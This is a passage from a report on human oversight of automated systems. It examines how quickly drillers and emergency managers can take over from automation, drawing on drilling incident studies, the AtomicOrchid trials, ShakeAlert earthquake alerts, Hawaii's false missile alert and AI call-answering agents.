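To take over, a supervisor must notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do, and act. In an invented example, gas enters the well at a steady 100 litres a minute, and an alarm sounds when the tanks have gained 1,000 litres.

| Step | What happens | Time | Gas in the well at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The tank alarm sounds | 10 minutes | 1,000 litres |
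| Understanding | The driller rules out a faulty sensor and mud returning from cracks | 3 minutes | 1,300 litres |
| Deciding | The driller chooses to close the well | 1 minute | 1,400 litres |
| Acting | The driller lifts the bit, stops the pumps and closes the preventer | 2 minutes | 1,600 litres |

A better alarm would save the most time. If software compared the flow in and out of the well and raised an alarm after one minute of excess flow, the takeover would take 7 minutes instead of 16 and let in 700 litres. But if the driller had been watching the automation passively and needed five extra minutes to understand the situation, the total would rise to 12 minutes and 1,200 litres, removing more than half the benefit of the better alarm. In a real kick, the flow tends to speed up, so more fluid enters in the later minutes.

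The last step is the easiest to time, because engineers can test the equipment. API Standard 53, an American standard for blowout preventers, allows up to 45 seconds for the rams of a seabed preventer to close and 60 seconds for its ring-shaped seal. Times for the human steps vary much more, and neither of the figures given here comes from drillers handling a kick. The Halden reactor crews took between seconds and minutes just to notice an abnormal rise in power, and Johnsen and Park's ten minutes for a whole response in a crisis would take up most of the time in this example.

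A failure on the rig Mærsk Gallant shows why understanding the problem can be the slowest part of taking over. The rig was using managed pressure drilling, which uses valves and pumps to control well pressure more precisely than the weight of the mud alone can. A sensor failed, and the automatic control opened a valve too far. *Reporting of incidents in automated systems during drilling operations* (Ottermo, Wille and colleagues, 2023) states that the well pressure kept falling until the drilling team understood what was happening. Because the automation had been acting alone, the team had to recognise that it was causing the problem before they could correct it.

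### The SINTEF study of automated drilling incidents

Ottermo and her colleagues work mainly at SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, and did their study for the regulator now called Havtil. They reviewed documents, spoke with 37 people from oil companies, drilling companies and suppliers in nine group interviews, and ran a workshop with eight industry representatives. They first published the results in Norwegian in 2021, so the study does not cover the newest systems.

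The study was about how companies detect and report incidents, involving both automation that controls equipment and software that only advises. It shows what kinds of problems occur, but it can't be used to estimate how often they occur.

Many of the problems were mundane. Crews switched off anti-collision systems because a sensor had failed. They also forgot to switch automatic functions back on after maintenance, so the driller may wait for a protective function that is not running. Software lost contact with a mud pump, somebody loaded the wrong configuration file, and simulations from different suppliers gave different results for the same operation.

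Interviewees also listed errors that companies rarely or never report. These include confusion over units and over whether a comma marks the decimal point or separates thousands. A limit of "1,250" could mean 1.25 or 1250, and an automatic system will apply whichever value it receives. Crews also avoid or override functions that tend to stop the operation, which sometimes removes a protective barrier built into the software.

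Interviewees said that the reporting culture was good and that people reported even small deviations. But companies most systematically reported incidents that stopped the rig, with a strong focus on which supplier was responsible for the lost time. Ottermo and colleagues suggest that this could come at the expense of safety. Some rigs have a recorder with a button that drillers can press when something seems wrong. Pressing it sends an email to the responsible staff, but no formal rule requires them to follow up.

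The most serious gap for judging takeovers is that reports may leave out cases in which people stepped in and recovered the situation. Those cases would show how long a successful takeover takes. Without them, a company knows about its failures but learns little about how close it came to an accident on some days that seemed uneventful.

Automation may also prevent incidents that nobody counts. One supplier recorded up to 300 interventions by its system to prevent an incident or a deviation between January and April 2021, or up to about two and a half a day across an unstated number of rigs. Some may have been trivial, but a company could use such records to find out what the driller was doing each time and whether they had noticed the problem.

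Havtil's *Automated reporting of faults and incidents* describes a follow-up project that looked at automatic reporting, partly because drillers already have so much to do. Asking them to write more reports would distract them from the well.

Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025), who work at the regulator Havtil, write that the industry has less experience with AI than with other technologies because incidents involving it "are not reported, investigated and studied". Most of the AI they see offshore still gives advice, but some automated drilling systems have begun to control parts of the process under human supervision. Many experts and managers tell them that such systems will be safe because a person will always be there to intervene. Yet Havtil finds that projects often focus on normal operations and neglect how the system would perform in an accident.

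### When the automation reaches its limit

*Challenges and Opportunities of Implementing the Operators' Perspective* (Holen, Aalberg and Johnsen, 2023) describes what a takeover can be like for the driller. It draws on interviews with 27 professionals who worked on two automated drilling projects, including drilling crews, suppliers and human factors specialists. The projects combined decision support with partly automated control, and one also put robots on the drill floor.

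When a system reached its operating limits, it switched itself off. The operator then had to decide what to do next, often without a clear idea of what the system had been doing or why. Interviewees said automated systems were still far from giving real help with that decision.

Training was also weak. Some supplier staff thought crews would need no training once robots arrived, and untrained people sometimes went offshore to use the systems because of staff shortages and crew rotations. Crew members wanted simulator practice in situations near the system's limits. One supplier had built a full-scale test facility where crews could practise taking over by hand.

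These accounts come from two projects, so they cannot show how often takeovers fail. But they fit Bainbridge's warning about the tasks automation leaves to operators.

The number of drillers in this position is growing. According to DigiWells' *2025 Friday show* (2025), from a Norwegian drilling research centre, every floating rig on the Norwegian continental shelf would have the same automated system by the end of the year. The system has functions for detecting faults and keeping the operation within safe limits, but it still needs a driller to use it to drill the well.

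### NORCE's three hypothetical scenarios

Researchers at NORCE, the Norwegian institute that developed this system, have examined what could go wrong as such software becomes more autonomous. Their paper, *A technical perspective to human oversight in complex drilling automation systems*, deals with systems that use AI. Havtil summarised the paper's three hypothetical scenarios in 2026. The figures in the examples below are invented.

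In the first case, an autonomous system drills using uncertain data, and the driller cannot see enough of its reasoning to intervene in time. For example, the system might estimate from normal pipe torque that the hole is clean, although it has had no good pressure reading from the bottom of the well for twenty minutes. If the screen shows the estimate but not the age of the last good pressure reading, the driller has no reason to question the estimate.

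In the second scenario, an AI system controls the pressure during managed pressure drilling while a person supervises. The supervisor may lose track of the situation if the basis for the system's decisions is not visible. Suppose a little gas enters the well and the system slowly closes the choke to keep the pressure steady. The pressure on the screen looks perfect, and the best evidence of a kick is how far the choke has moved. A supervisor who watches only the pressure would miss the kick.

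In the third, a language model makes an error in the drilling plan, and the planners do not understand the model's limitations well enough to use it correctly. The model only advises, and the error could happen days before drilling, but the error could make a later takeover harder. If the plan understates the pressure in a layer of rock, the driller may dismiss the first signs of a kick because, according to the plan, one is unlikely there.

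The scenarios are useful for deciding what to show on a screen and what to test, but they don't establish whether any of these accidents has happened or how likely one is.

Some of the same researchers had earlier designed a system that was meant to drill autonomously, with the driller as a fallback "pilot". Cayeux, Daireaux and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Decision-Making While Drilling*, combined physical models with learned methods and tested the system on a virtual rig. It chooses the series of actions with the shortest expected time to the planned depth:

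expected time = time to carry out the actions + sum over possible incidents of (chance of the incident × time to recover from it)

Suppose a fast plan takes 20 hours but has a 10% chance of getting the pipe stuck, which would add 50 hours. Its expected time is 25 hours. A slower plan takes 22 hours and has a 2% chance of the same problem, so its expected time is 23 hours and the system would choose it.

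Counting accidents as hours of delay is a sensible way to discourage reckless drilling, but it is a poor measure of an accident that could kill people. Cayeux and colleagues also included separate layers of protection against failures and against commands that exceed the limits of the machines or the drilling process. The driller takes over when automatic recovery has failed, but the study left out well control and managed pressure drilling, so its tests do not show whether the driller would cope with a kick.

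### How Safe Mode Management buys time

Safe Mode Management is a method for moving from automatic to manual control. Researchers at NORCE developed it with engineers from Sekal and the equipment maker National Oilwell Varco, and presented it at a drilling conference in March 2021. Rodica Mihai, a senior researcher at NORCE, told Havtil that the system enters a temporary safe state instead of stopping abruptly or leaving everything to the operator. This gives the operator time to assess the situation.

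During ordinary drilling, such a handover could work like this:

1. The software detects that it can no longer continue safely, for instance because two pressure sensors disagree.
2. It checks what the rig is doing, since the right response depends on whether the bit is drilling, the pipe is moving or the crew is adding a length of pipe.
3. It stops drilling ahead and lifts the bit slightly, but keeps the mud flowing and the pipe turning slowly.
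4. It tells the driller what went wrong, what it has done, and how long the well can stay like this.
5. The driller checks the readings and accepts control. The manual controls start from the current pump rate and pipe speed, so nothing jumps when the driller touches them.
6. The software stops sending commands but continues to show its measurements and warnings.

The fifth step matters because a sudden change during the handover can cause a new problem. If the pumps are running at 2,000 litres a minute and the manual control is still set to 1,200 from its last use, the handover would lower the pressure in the well.

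Some conditions have no state that stays safe for long:

| Condition | Possible holding state | Why it may not last |
|---|---|---|
| Normal drilling | Bit off the bottom, mud flowing, pipe turning | The exposed rock can weaken |
| Moving pipe in or out | Pipe stopped, then turned slowly if possible | Pipe that stands still can stick |
| Losing mud into cracks | Slower pumps, with fresh mud added at the top | The rig can run out of mud, and a falling level can let gas in |
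| Kick | Pumps stopped, preventer closed | Gas rises through the mud and the pressure increases |

In the last condition, with the well closed, pressure can build even though nothing is moving on the rig and the well looks stable. Trapped gas has no room to expand as it rises, so it keeps most of its pressure and raises the pressure everywhere in the well. If the gas rises 300 metres in an hour through mud one and a half times as dense as water, the pressure can increase by up to about 44 bar, which could crack the rock. The crew still has to act, but closing the well gives them much more time to do so.

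A holding state should have a time limit shown on the screen, and the software should have a response ready in case nobody takes over. Otherwise the supervisor may treat "safe mode" as the end of the emergency.

### When suppliers' systems disagree

Several companies usually supply a rig's automated systems, which can produce different assessments of the same well. One may use the level in the mud tanks while another measures the flow out of the well. Two systems that read the same sensor may average its readings over different periods, use different models of the well, use different values for mud density, or have different alarm limits.

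Suppose gas will enter the well if the pressure at the bottom falls below 410 bar, and the rock will crack if it rises above 425. If one system estimates the pressure at 412 bar and another at 424, neither raises an alarm because both estimates are within the limits. But the estimates differ by 12 bar in a safe range only 15 bar wide, so the first system might request more pressure just as the second requests less.

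Separate software could alert a supervisor to such a conflict by comparing the estimates continuously and raising an alarm when the difference becomes large relative to the safe range. The alarm should show both estimates, the readings behind them and the age of each reading. It should not average the estimates to 418 bar, because that value looks safe and hides the disagreement. Until someone finds the cause, the agents should lose permission to make any change that would be dangerous if either estimate were correct.

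Mihai raises the same problem and says the industry needs ways to detect and flag these inconsistencies automatically. However, comparing the two systems can miss an error in data they share. If somebody enters the wrong mud density in a file that both systems use, both may calculate nearly the same wrong pressure.

Better connections between systems will help. IADC (2026) describes a full-scale test of D-WIS, a framework that lets drilling systems exchange information. Systems with no prior information about each other carried out drilling operations together, and the software replanned the sequence of operations during drilling. This is evidence that independently built systems can work together on a real operation. But a shared data format does not ensure that they interpret the data the same way, so a future test could deliberately give two of them conflicting readings.

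Mismatched screens and control systems can make a disagreement harder to resolve. In the projects that Holen and colleagues studied, the driller's cabin could have screens from one supplier, process control from another and a robotic system from a third, each with its own design and logic. Crews found this confusing, especially when alarms sounded. A driller who has three minutes to understand a kick should not lose time identifying which supplier's alarm is sounding.

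### Rig crews, onshore staff and the Macondo blowout

A second team on shore could help notice and understand problems, since it is not busy running the rig. The 2010 blowout at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico shows how useful that help could be and why access to data is not enough. According to *Missing focus on human factors* (2018), the disaster killed 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon rig and released 4.9 million barrels of oil.

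The crew was replacing heavy mud with seawater before leaving the well. From about 9 p.m., the pressure in the drill pipe rose although the pump rate was constant, a sign that fluid was entering the well. Mud began to overflow onto the rig floor between 9:40 and 9:43. The crew then tried to close the well, but gas was already above the blowout preventer, and the first explosion came at about 9:49.

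The crew therefore had about 40 minutes in which the data showed signs of trouble, and less than ten after the kick became obvious. They had also misread an earlier pressure test that should have warned them the well was not sealed. Holen and colleagues cite research which found that the crew did not understand critical signals and had a poor mental model of such tests. The operation was manual, so automation complacency doesn't explain the delay. People operating the equipment themselves can also fail to notice and understand a kick in time.

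The rig was sending its data to shore, and BP staff in Houston could view it, but nobody there had the job of monitoring it for signs of a kick. If somebody had noticed the rising pressure at 9:10 and phoned the rig, the crew would have had half an hour to investigate. By 9:42, the crew already knew anything a caller could have told them.

In 2016 the US offshore regulator, BSEE, began requiring real-time monitoring for floating rigs, seabed blowout preventers and wells with very high pressures and temperatures. Companies had to collect data on the preventer's controls, the mud system and conditions in the well, and have qualified people onshore who monitored the data and could contact the rig. A 2019 revision removed some of the detailed requirements and let companies explain in a plan how they would monitor.

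Such monitoring adds a second chance to notice a kick, but it can slow the response if the driller waits for permission from shore. In the earlier example, another 500 litres of gas would enter the well during a five-minute discussion. The driller should therefore be able to close the well without asking anyone. Onshore staff should also be able to call for a shut-in. If they and the driller disagree, the well should be closed while they sort it out, since the crew can reopen it if the closure was unnecessary.

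The link to shore can also fail. Interviewees told Ottermo and colleagues that losing contact with onshore support often disables functions that depend on it, and that companies rarely report this because the rig keeps working. The driller then loses the onshore staff's oversight and some of the automation at once. A company should measure how long its rigs spend without contact before it relies on onshore staff to catch what the driller misses.

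### Letting software close the well

If the human steps take too long, software can take over some of them. An automated shut-in system compares the flow into the well with the flow out, and often monitors the tank level too. When the difference stays above a limit for a set time, the system stops the rotation, lifts the pipe to the right height, stops the pumps and closes the preventer. This is conventional automation that acts on its own and notifies the driller during or after the sequence.

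In the example where gas enters the well at 100 litres a minute, a system that waits one minute to confirm the flow and needs two minutes to close the well would let in 300 litres. The driller who relied on the tank alarm let in 1,600 litres.

The trigger has to ignore ordinary changes in mud flow and tank levels. Each time the crew stops the pumps to add pipe, mud in the surface lines drains back to the tanks, so returns briefly exceed the pump rate. On a floating rig, waves also move the mud in the tanks. A system that treats these changes as kicks will close the well unnecessarily, and the pipe may stick while it is stationary. Engineers can require two independent signs before the system acts, but then a single failed sensor could prevent a necessary shut-in.

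A false shut-in is usually much less costly than a false emergency disconnection from the well, so the trigger can be fairly sensitive. Engineers could also give the driller 30 seconds to veto the shut-in. In this example, the delay would add only 50 litres of gas, and a driller who knows about a pump test or a mud transfer could prevent a false shut-in. The well would still close if the driller were away from the screen.

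After an automated system closes a well during a kick, the driller still has to check that the well is sealed, read the pressures and bring the gas out safely, but has more time to find out what happened. A trial of such a system should report how much gas entered before each shut-in, how many kicks the system missed, and how often it closed a well unnecessarily.

### Timing surprise takeovers

Simulator trials could show whether drillers can take over in time. Holen and colleagues cite a 2013 training-simulator study of partly automated drilling, which found that the risk of errors correlated with the degree of automation. That is a reason for concern, but a company also needs to know how many minutes its own drillers need to take over.

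In a useful trial, some drillers would run a simulated well by hand while others supervised automation on an identical well. After several quiet hours, each would face an unexpected fault. Some would get a real kick and others a sensor failure that looked like one, because otherwise a driller who closed the well at every alarm would get a perfect score. The researchers would record when each driller first looked at the relevant reading, correctly explained the problem, chose a response and finished closing the well. They would also record how much gas had entered by then and whether the well could have withstood it.

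A trial would need about 36 drillers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-minute difference in takeover time, if takeover times typically vary by three minutes either side of the average. Testing six drillers six times each would not be equivalent, because only the first fault is a complete surprise.

Other groups should supervise three wells at once, with a routine problem on one well just before the kick starts on another. Companies create this situation when they give one person more rigs, and times measured on a single well would understate how long a takeover takes in it. Some trials should also include a lost link to shore or conflicting information from two suppliers' systems.

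Average times could still be misleading. Suppose drillers close the well in six minutes on average, but one in twenty takes fifteen. A well that can withstand only ten minutes of gas flowing in would be unsafe with one of those slower drillers in charge. The company would need an earlier alarm or an automatic shut-in, even though most of its drillers were fast enough in the test.

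## Whether approval costs too much time in emergency management

A driller can usually reopen a well that was closed by mistake, so closing it is often a safe way to wait for approval. Emergency managers have fewer safe ways to wait. Floodwater keeps rising while an evacuation order sits unread for ten minutes, but a wrong order may send people onto a road that is about to flood. False warnings also lead some people to ignore the next one.

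The time available ranges from seconds in an earthquake to days before a hurricane, so whether an approval step takes too long depends on the emergency. Researchers at Nottingham and Southampton studied both approval and monitoring in a game about a radiation leak.

### The AtomicOrchid field trials

In AtomicOrchid, players on a university campus rescue virtual casualties, animals and dangerous materials from a spreading cloud of simulated radioactive gas. Every target needs two players with the right roles, such as a medic and a firefighter for a casualty. The players move around a 400 by 400 metre area with phones that show the radiation only where they are standing, while headquarters sees the whole cloud. Players who absorb too much radiation die in the game.

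A planning agent decides which pair goes to which target. It is conventional automation, since engineers wrote the planning method. It simulates possible assignments, accounting for the cloud's movement and the players' health, and picks the combination with the best expected result.

*In-the-loop or on-the-loop?* (Fischer, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2017) describes two trials with this agent, each with two sessions. Sixteen people, mostly students, took part in the on-the-loop trial. They played for 30 minutes and spent about an hour on briefing, training and a group discussion. The agent sent assignments straight to the players' phones, and they could accept or reject them. It made a new plan whenever a pair rescued a target or a player rejected an assignment. Headquarters could watch, but could intervene only by text message.

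In the in-the-loop trial, headquarters decided when to ask for a plan and had to approve it before the players saw it. One coordinator could edit assignments by dragging them on a screen or tell the agent to keep an existing assignment. A second coordinator watched the map.

| | On-the-loop | In-the-loop |
|---|---|---|
| Assignments sent to players | 51 | 39 |
| Assignments players accepted | 24 (47%) | 30 (77%) |
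| Assignments players completed | 21 (41%) | 28 (72%) |
| Targets rescued | 23 of 32 (72%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |

Fischer and colleagues conclude that approval worked better, because players accepted and completed a larger share of their assignments. But the players rescued about the same share of the targets either way.

Part of the difference in completed assignments comes from how they were counted. Headquarters changed 11 of the agent's 45 proposals in the second trial, so players could not fail at those. Dividing the 28 completed assignments by all 50 proposals, including five that headquarters created itself, lowers the completion rate from 72% to 56%. In the first trial, frequent replanning produced many assignments that the agent soon withdrew. Players rescued more targets per session with approval, 14 compared with 11.5, but they also had more targets to choose from.

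The interface also changed between the trials. In the second, the phones showed each assignment on a map, which seems to have reduced confusion about where to go and with whom. Fischer and colleagues warn that this and differences between the groups may have affected the comparison. Their significance tests also treat the assignments as independent, although they come from only four sessions. One team in the first trial agreed to ignore the agent altogether, and a few such decisions can change the percentages substantially.

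### What the coordinators corrected, and what went wrong

In the on-the-loop trial, the agent's plans were efficient in theory but often split up people who were already working together. Players followed 21 of 23 instructions that kept an existing pair together, half of those that made them change partners after finishing a task, and 22% of those that interrupted a task. They followed one of 17 instructions to join a distant player. One player hesitated before setting off to find her new partner. By the time she reached him two minutes later, the agent had given him another task.

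Headquarters could see this happening but could do little about it. It sent 16 messages about who should do what, and players acted on five. The trial therefore tested a weak form of supervision by exception, in which the supervisor had no working veto. A fairer test would have let headquarters cancel an assignment with one click.

Approval let coordinators prevent such interruptions. In one case, two players were already walking to a target, but one of them had not pressed "accept", so the agent proposed a different target for them. The coordinator noticed, told the agent to keep the existing assignment and asked for a new plan. This took 24 seconds from the first request to the approval of the corrected plan, and the players never knew about it.

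The worst error was also a coordinator's. At the start of one session, he called the agent's plan "stupid" and replaced three of its four targets with ones close to the radioactive cloud. Headquarters later had to cancel two assignments, and two players "died" trying to rescue a target. Players completed only one of the three changed assignments. The agent could predict the cloud's movement, but the software didn't warn the coordinator of the danger. Fischer and colleagues suggest that the agent should comment on a person's changes or simulate their results. A limit on expected radiation that also covered edited orders might have blocked the change.

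Coordinators also approved some plans quickly and without discussion, even though the game lasted only half an hour and there were two people at headquarters. These approvals led to needless changes of partner.

The trials also give a rough idea of how much time approval takes. After dropping off a target, a pair received its next assignment in 7 seconds in a typical on-the-loop episode and 18 seconds in a typical in-the-loop episode. The coordinator took 12 of those 18 seconds to request a plan and only 2 to approve it. If approval added 11 seconds after each of 14 rescues, the pairs would lose about two and a half minutes in total per session, or about 2% of the 120 minutes that four pairs have between them in a half-hour session. This estimate rests on one episode from each trial, and the loss would be much higher if the coordinators had other work to do.

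### The agent against human coordination alone

Ramchurn, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Human-Agent Collaboration for Disaster Response*, compared the agent with a human coordinator working without it. Twenty-four participants played in three groups of eight, and each group had 16 targets to rescue. A different member of the research team ran headquarters each time.

| | Targets rescued | Average health at the end (0 to 100) |
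|---|---|---|
| Coordinator without the agent | 8 | 40 |
| With the agent, first session | 12 | 91 |
| With the agent, second session | 11 | 72 |

The human coordinator sent 43 messages assigning tasks. Players discussed 15 of them and tried to follow 10 but, largely because of misunderstandings, only two led to a rescue. The players made the other six rescues on their own initiative. When there was an agent, headquarters let it assign most of the tasks and spent its own time steering people around the cloud.

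Headquarters could still correct the agent's errors. In one case, the agent calculated that the cloud would cover a target before any player could reach it. The coordinator sent players anyway, and they rescued the target because they could run faster than the agent had estimated.

These results favour the agent, but they compare two sessions with one. They also compare short, structured instructions with free text in a shared chat, so some of the benefit may come from the "accept" and "reject" buttons. A human coordinator with the same buttons might have done much better.

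The two sessions with the agent appear to be the same ones that Fischer and colleagues later described as their on-the-loop trial, since the numbers of players and rescues match. If so, the two papers are not independent evidence for the agent. Together, they show that no player died in the on-the-loop sessions, where the lowest final health was 41, whereas there were at least two deaths in the in-the-loop sessions. Neither paper points out this difference. There were too few sessions to conclude that approval is more dangerous, but the difference is a reason to count injuries as well as completed tasks.

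A game like this is a good way to see how plans fail when tired people have to carry them out. The players ran, shouted and argued, and they refused to leave their partners, which no simulation of the agent had predicted. But the game can't show how many lives either arrangement would save, because most players were students, nobody was in danger, and headquarters had one incident to manage and no calls from hospitals or politicians. Professional crews also train to change partners on command, so they might follow the agent more readily.

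### Earthquake alerts that nobody approves

An earthquake warning cannot wait even 11 seconds. ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey (USGS) early warning system for California, Oregon and Washington, is conventional automation that acts without human approval. An earthquake sends out fast, weak waves followed by slower, damaging ones. Sensors near the source detect the first waves, and software estimates the earthquake's size and location and alerts people farther away.

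Earthquake alerts go out at fixed thresholds. According to the State of California's *Wireless Emergency Alerts*, the government's phone alert system warns people of earthquakes of magnitude 5.0 or more if they should expect at least light shaking (level IV on the intensity scale). The MyShake app uses lower thresholds of magnitude 4.5 and weak shaking (level III).

A magnitude 5.7 earthquake in Nevada in December 2024 shows how little time there is to approve a warning. It struck about 63 km east of Carson City, and ShakeAlert issued its first message 16.3 seconds after it began. The damaging waves travel at roughly 3.5 km a second, so by then they had gone 57 km and were less than two seconds from the city. If an official had taken 30 seconds to approve the message, the waves would have travelled another 105 km, and everyone within about 160 km would have felt the earthquake before receiving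 the warning.

Delivering an alert also takes time. The Congressional Research Service's *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System* (2025) reports that messages sent through the government's phone system often arrived after the shaking had started, while apps usually delivered them in under five seconds. ShakeAlert sent 41 public alerts between October 2019 and September 2023. It missed 12 earthquakes in that period because it put seven in the wrong place and underestimated five.

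On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert warned people about a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City that had not happened. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) gives a preliminary explanation. The software misread signals from five stations as an earthquake. Three of the stations gave false readings because of a communications fault between Reno and the data centres. The fourth had a faulty seismometer, and the fifth picked up local noise in a city. The software's safeguards against such signals were not sufficient.

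Three of the stations shared a fault, so their agreement was weak evidence for the alert. A person with a few seconds to decide would probably have approved it too. Having the software require agreement between stations that use separate communication links would be a better safeguard, provided this doesn't delay real alerts.

A duty officer who cannot approve an earthquake alert in time can still cancel a false one and explain the mistake. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2025), members of Congress acknowledged that USGS had quickly removed the false alert, but wrote that the alert had confused emergency managers and the public as far away as the San Francisco Bay Area.

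The system can also overestimate a real earthquake. In June 2026, a magnitude 5.6 earthquake struck near Willits in northern California, and more than a million people received alerts, according to CBS News' *Northern California 5.6 magnitude earthquake prompts ShakeAlerts for over 1 million people* (2026). The first estimate of its size was too high, so the warning area extended to Reno, more than 180 miles away. Palma (2026), in *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans*, quotes Christie Rowe, director of the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, who would rather get an alert and feel nothing than miss one that mattered.

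Her preference is reasonable because a false earthquake alert is only a small inconvenience for most people. They take cover for a minute, and trains may slow down. A USGS study, *How low should we alert*, used records of 143 earthquakes to measure the trade-off. A lower alert threshold reduces the number of people who get no warning of strong shaking, but alerts more people who feel only weak shaking. With the best thresholds, most of these extra alerts went to areas where people would probably feel some shaking, which should help people keep trusting the system.

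An automatic system also needs a clear limit on who may use it. Global Times' *China earthquake authority says institute violated rules over false magnitude-7.7 alert* gives the Chinese authorities' account of a case from August 2026. The official network sent alerts six seconds after an earthquake that turned out to be magnitude 4.7. A private institute's system estimated the magnitude at 7.7 and sent that figure to phones across the country in the official network's name. The authorities had ended the institute's permission to distribute alerts in July, but its system could evidently still reach the phones. When an operator loses permission, its software also needs to be disconnected.

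### Hawaii's false missile alert

Giving the decision to a person does not prevent false alerts. On 13 January 2018, an officer at Hawaii's emergency management agency sent phones across the state a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile, with instructions to seek shelter immediately and a statement that this was not a drill.

The Federal Communications Commission found that a supervisor had started an unannounced drill during a shift change. The drill's recorded message included the word "exercise", but also the sentence "This is not a drill." Other officers understood that it was an exercise, but the one who sent the alert said in a written statement that he had believed the attack was real. He chose the live alert from a menu and clicked "yes" when prompted to confirm.

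The confirmation box was a poor check because it only checked that the officer meant to send the alert. He did mean to, because he mistakenly believed the missile was real. Requiring a second officer to confirm the source of the threat would have tested that belief, and colleagues in the same room knew it was a drill. If people had twelve minutes to find shelter from a real missile, a 30-second check would use about 4% of that time. The agency introduced a two-person rule after the incident.

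The agency then took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones because it had no message ready for withdrawing a false alert. Centres that let software send warnings should prepare a correction alongside each warning and let one person send the correction without further approval. Withdrawing a warning can also be dangerous, so that person needs to check first that there is no threat.

### Evacuation orders

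Officials usually have more time to decide on an evacuation. Suppose that a town has 6,000 cars and one road out, which carries 1,200 cars an hour, so that everyone needs five hours to leave. If the flood is due in eight hours, officials have up to three hours to check the forecast, and a ten-minute review costs nothing. If it is due in five hours, every ten minutes of delay leaves 200 cars behind. (The numbers are invented.)

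In the first case, there is enough time for approval. In the second, software could save time without issuing the evacuation order. It could draft the message, mark the streets at risk, and ask bus drivers to go to their depots while the official reads the forecast. If the official decides against evacuation, the drivers go home. Officials can also settle part of the decision before the storm, for example by agreeing on the river level at which a given district must evacuate. On the day, they only have to confirm that the gauge is working and that the road is open.

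A fully automatic order would make sense only where the danger can arrive before anyone can respond, such as below a failing dam. There, the risk of a false order might be acceptable, by the same expected-loss reasoning that applies to a rig's emergency disconnection. In most floods, an official has time to phone someone who can see the river.

### One pilot and several drones

Police and fire services use drones to look at an incident before crews arrive. A minute's delay matters because a drone flying at 15 metres a second covers 900 metres in that time. But unlike a well, a drone has a fairly dependable safe state, since it can usually hover, return to its base or land.

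US rules bar one person from flying more than one small drone at a time without a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for flights beyond the pilot's sight. The proposal moved away from individual waivers and from having a pilot steer one aircraft. It gave more responsibility to the organisation operating the drones and included a "flight coordinator" who oversees largely automated flights.

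It is hard to judge whether a permitted number of drones per person is safe without knowing the conditions attached to it. A supervisor has one situation to follow when four drones search a field for a missing child, but four when the drones are sent to a fire, a burglary and two road accidents, so the fan-out is likely to be lower in the second case. The conditions should also cover what every drone does if the data link fails.

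Ramchurn, Huynh and colleagues (2015), in *HAC-ER*, describe a prototype that divides this work between two people. A commander marks places to inspect, and conventional planning software assigns a drone to each. The commander can overrule the assignment for one drone, and the software then reassigns the others. A second operator can take over any drone with an on-screen joystick, and the commander's screen shows that a person is flying it.

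Under that division, routine flying needs no approval, but a person can take control when the picture matters. It can also cause conflicts, for example if the second operator grounds a drone because of the wind while the commander is relying on it to check a collapsed building. The team developed the prototype with emergency responders and tested its parts with more than 100 users, but did not report using it in a real disaster.

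### AI agents that answer calls

Some US dispatch centres use AI voice agents based on language models to answer their non-emergency lines. The agents can take reports of noisy parties or abandoned cars by themselves, which gives staff more time for emergency calls. The danger is that people also ring these lines about emergencies because they do not know the right number or do not realise how ill someone is.

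The agent therefore needs triggers for handing the caller to a person, and these should not depend only on its own judgement of the call. Sensible triggers include any mention of a weapon, fire, injury or trouble breathing. Others are a caller who stops answering, speech the agent cannot understand, and a request for a human. A separate program could check the transcript for trigger words while the agent talks.

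Transferring too many calls is much better than transferring too few. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 callers have a real emergency. An agent that transfers 300 calls, including all 20 emergencies, still saves staff from answering 700. One that transfers only 100 saves them another 200, but if it misses a single emergency, someone may die while still talking to the agent. The number of calls an agent has handled is therefore poor evidence of its safety. A centre would need to know how many emergencies the agent failed to transfer and how long it delayed the ones it did transfer, so people have to listen to a sample of the calls it handled alone.

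### Disaster assistants built on language models

Researchers are also designing teams of language-model agents that analyse maps and satellite images after a disaster. *GeoFaham* (2026) proposes a system in which one agent makes a plan and gives the others their tasks, such as finding the hospitals inside a flooded area. Before it assigns the next step, it checks that the earlier result exists and is of the right kind. Otherwise an agent might list hospitals in a flood zone that an earlier step had failed to map.

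This is an advisory system and a research proposal. Its check is useful, but it confirms only that a flood map exists, and the map could be out of date. *GeoDisaster* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, sorts their failures into twelve types, including using the wrong region, time or unit, stopping too early, and reaching a weak conclusion despite good evidence. Several of these would be hard to detect for an official who sees only a polished summary and not the map.

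HAC-ER recorded which reports each decision relied on. If someone later found that a report of a collapsed building was wrong, the software could trace every drone flight and rescue assignment based on it and alert the people responsible. Approvals in a disaster often rest on information that changes within the hour, so a centre also needs a way to reopen decisions.

### Evidence that would settle the choice

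| Action | Reasonable arrangement now | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake alert | Software acts alone, and a person can cancel | Evidence that false alerts make people ignore real ones |
| Missile alert | Two people confirm the source | Drills in which the second person takes too long to answer |
| Evacuation order | An official approves a prepared order | Past floods in which software would have ordered evacuation earlier, with no more false orders |
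| Assigning rescue crews | Either, with a working veto | Repeated exercises that compare the two with the same screens |
| Sending a drone to look | Software acts alone on approved routes | Records of collisions, lost links and late takeovers |
| Answering a non-emergency call | Software acts alone, with a low threshold for transfer | The share of real emergencies it fails to transfer |

Assigning rescue crews is the least settled of these choices, and researchers could study it fairly cheaply. They could run AtomicOrchid again with the same phones, targets and coordinators, and change only whether the agent's plan waits for approval or goes out unless headquarters vetoes it. If the number of rescues typically varies by two from one session to the next, they would need about 16 sessions under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of two rescues. With eight players on the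 ground in each session, the study would need 256 people, at least some of whom should be working firefighters and medics.

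## What trust in routine operation rests on

Most shifts in an operations centre are uneventful, so supervisors mainly see an agent when it is working well. Their trust grows with each of these shifts, whether or not the agent could handle one where something goes wrong.

### Trust that matches what an agent can do

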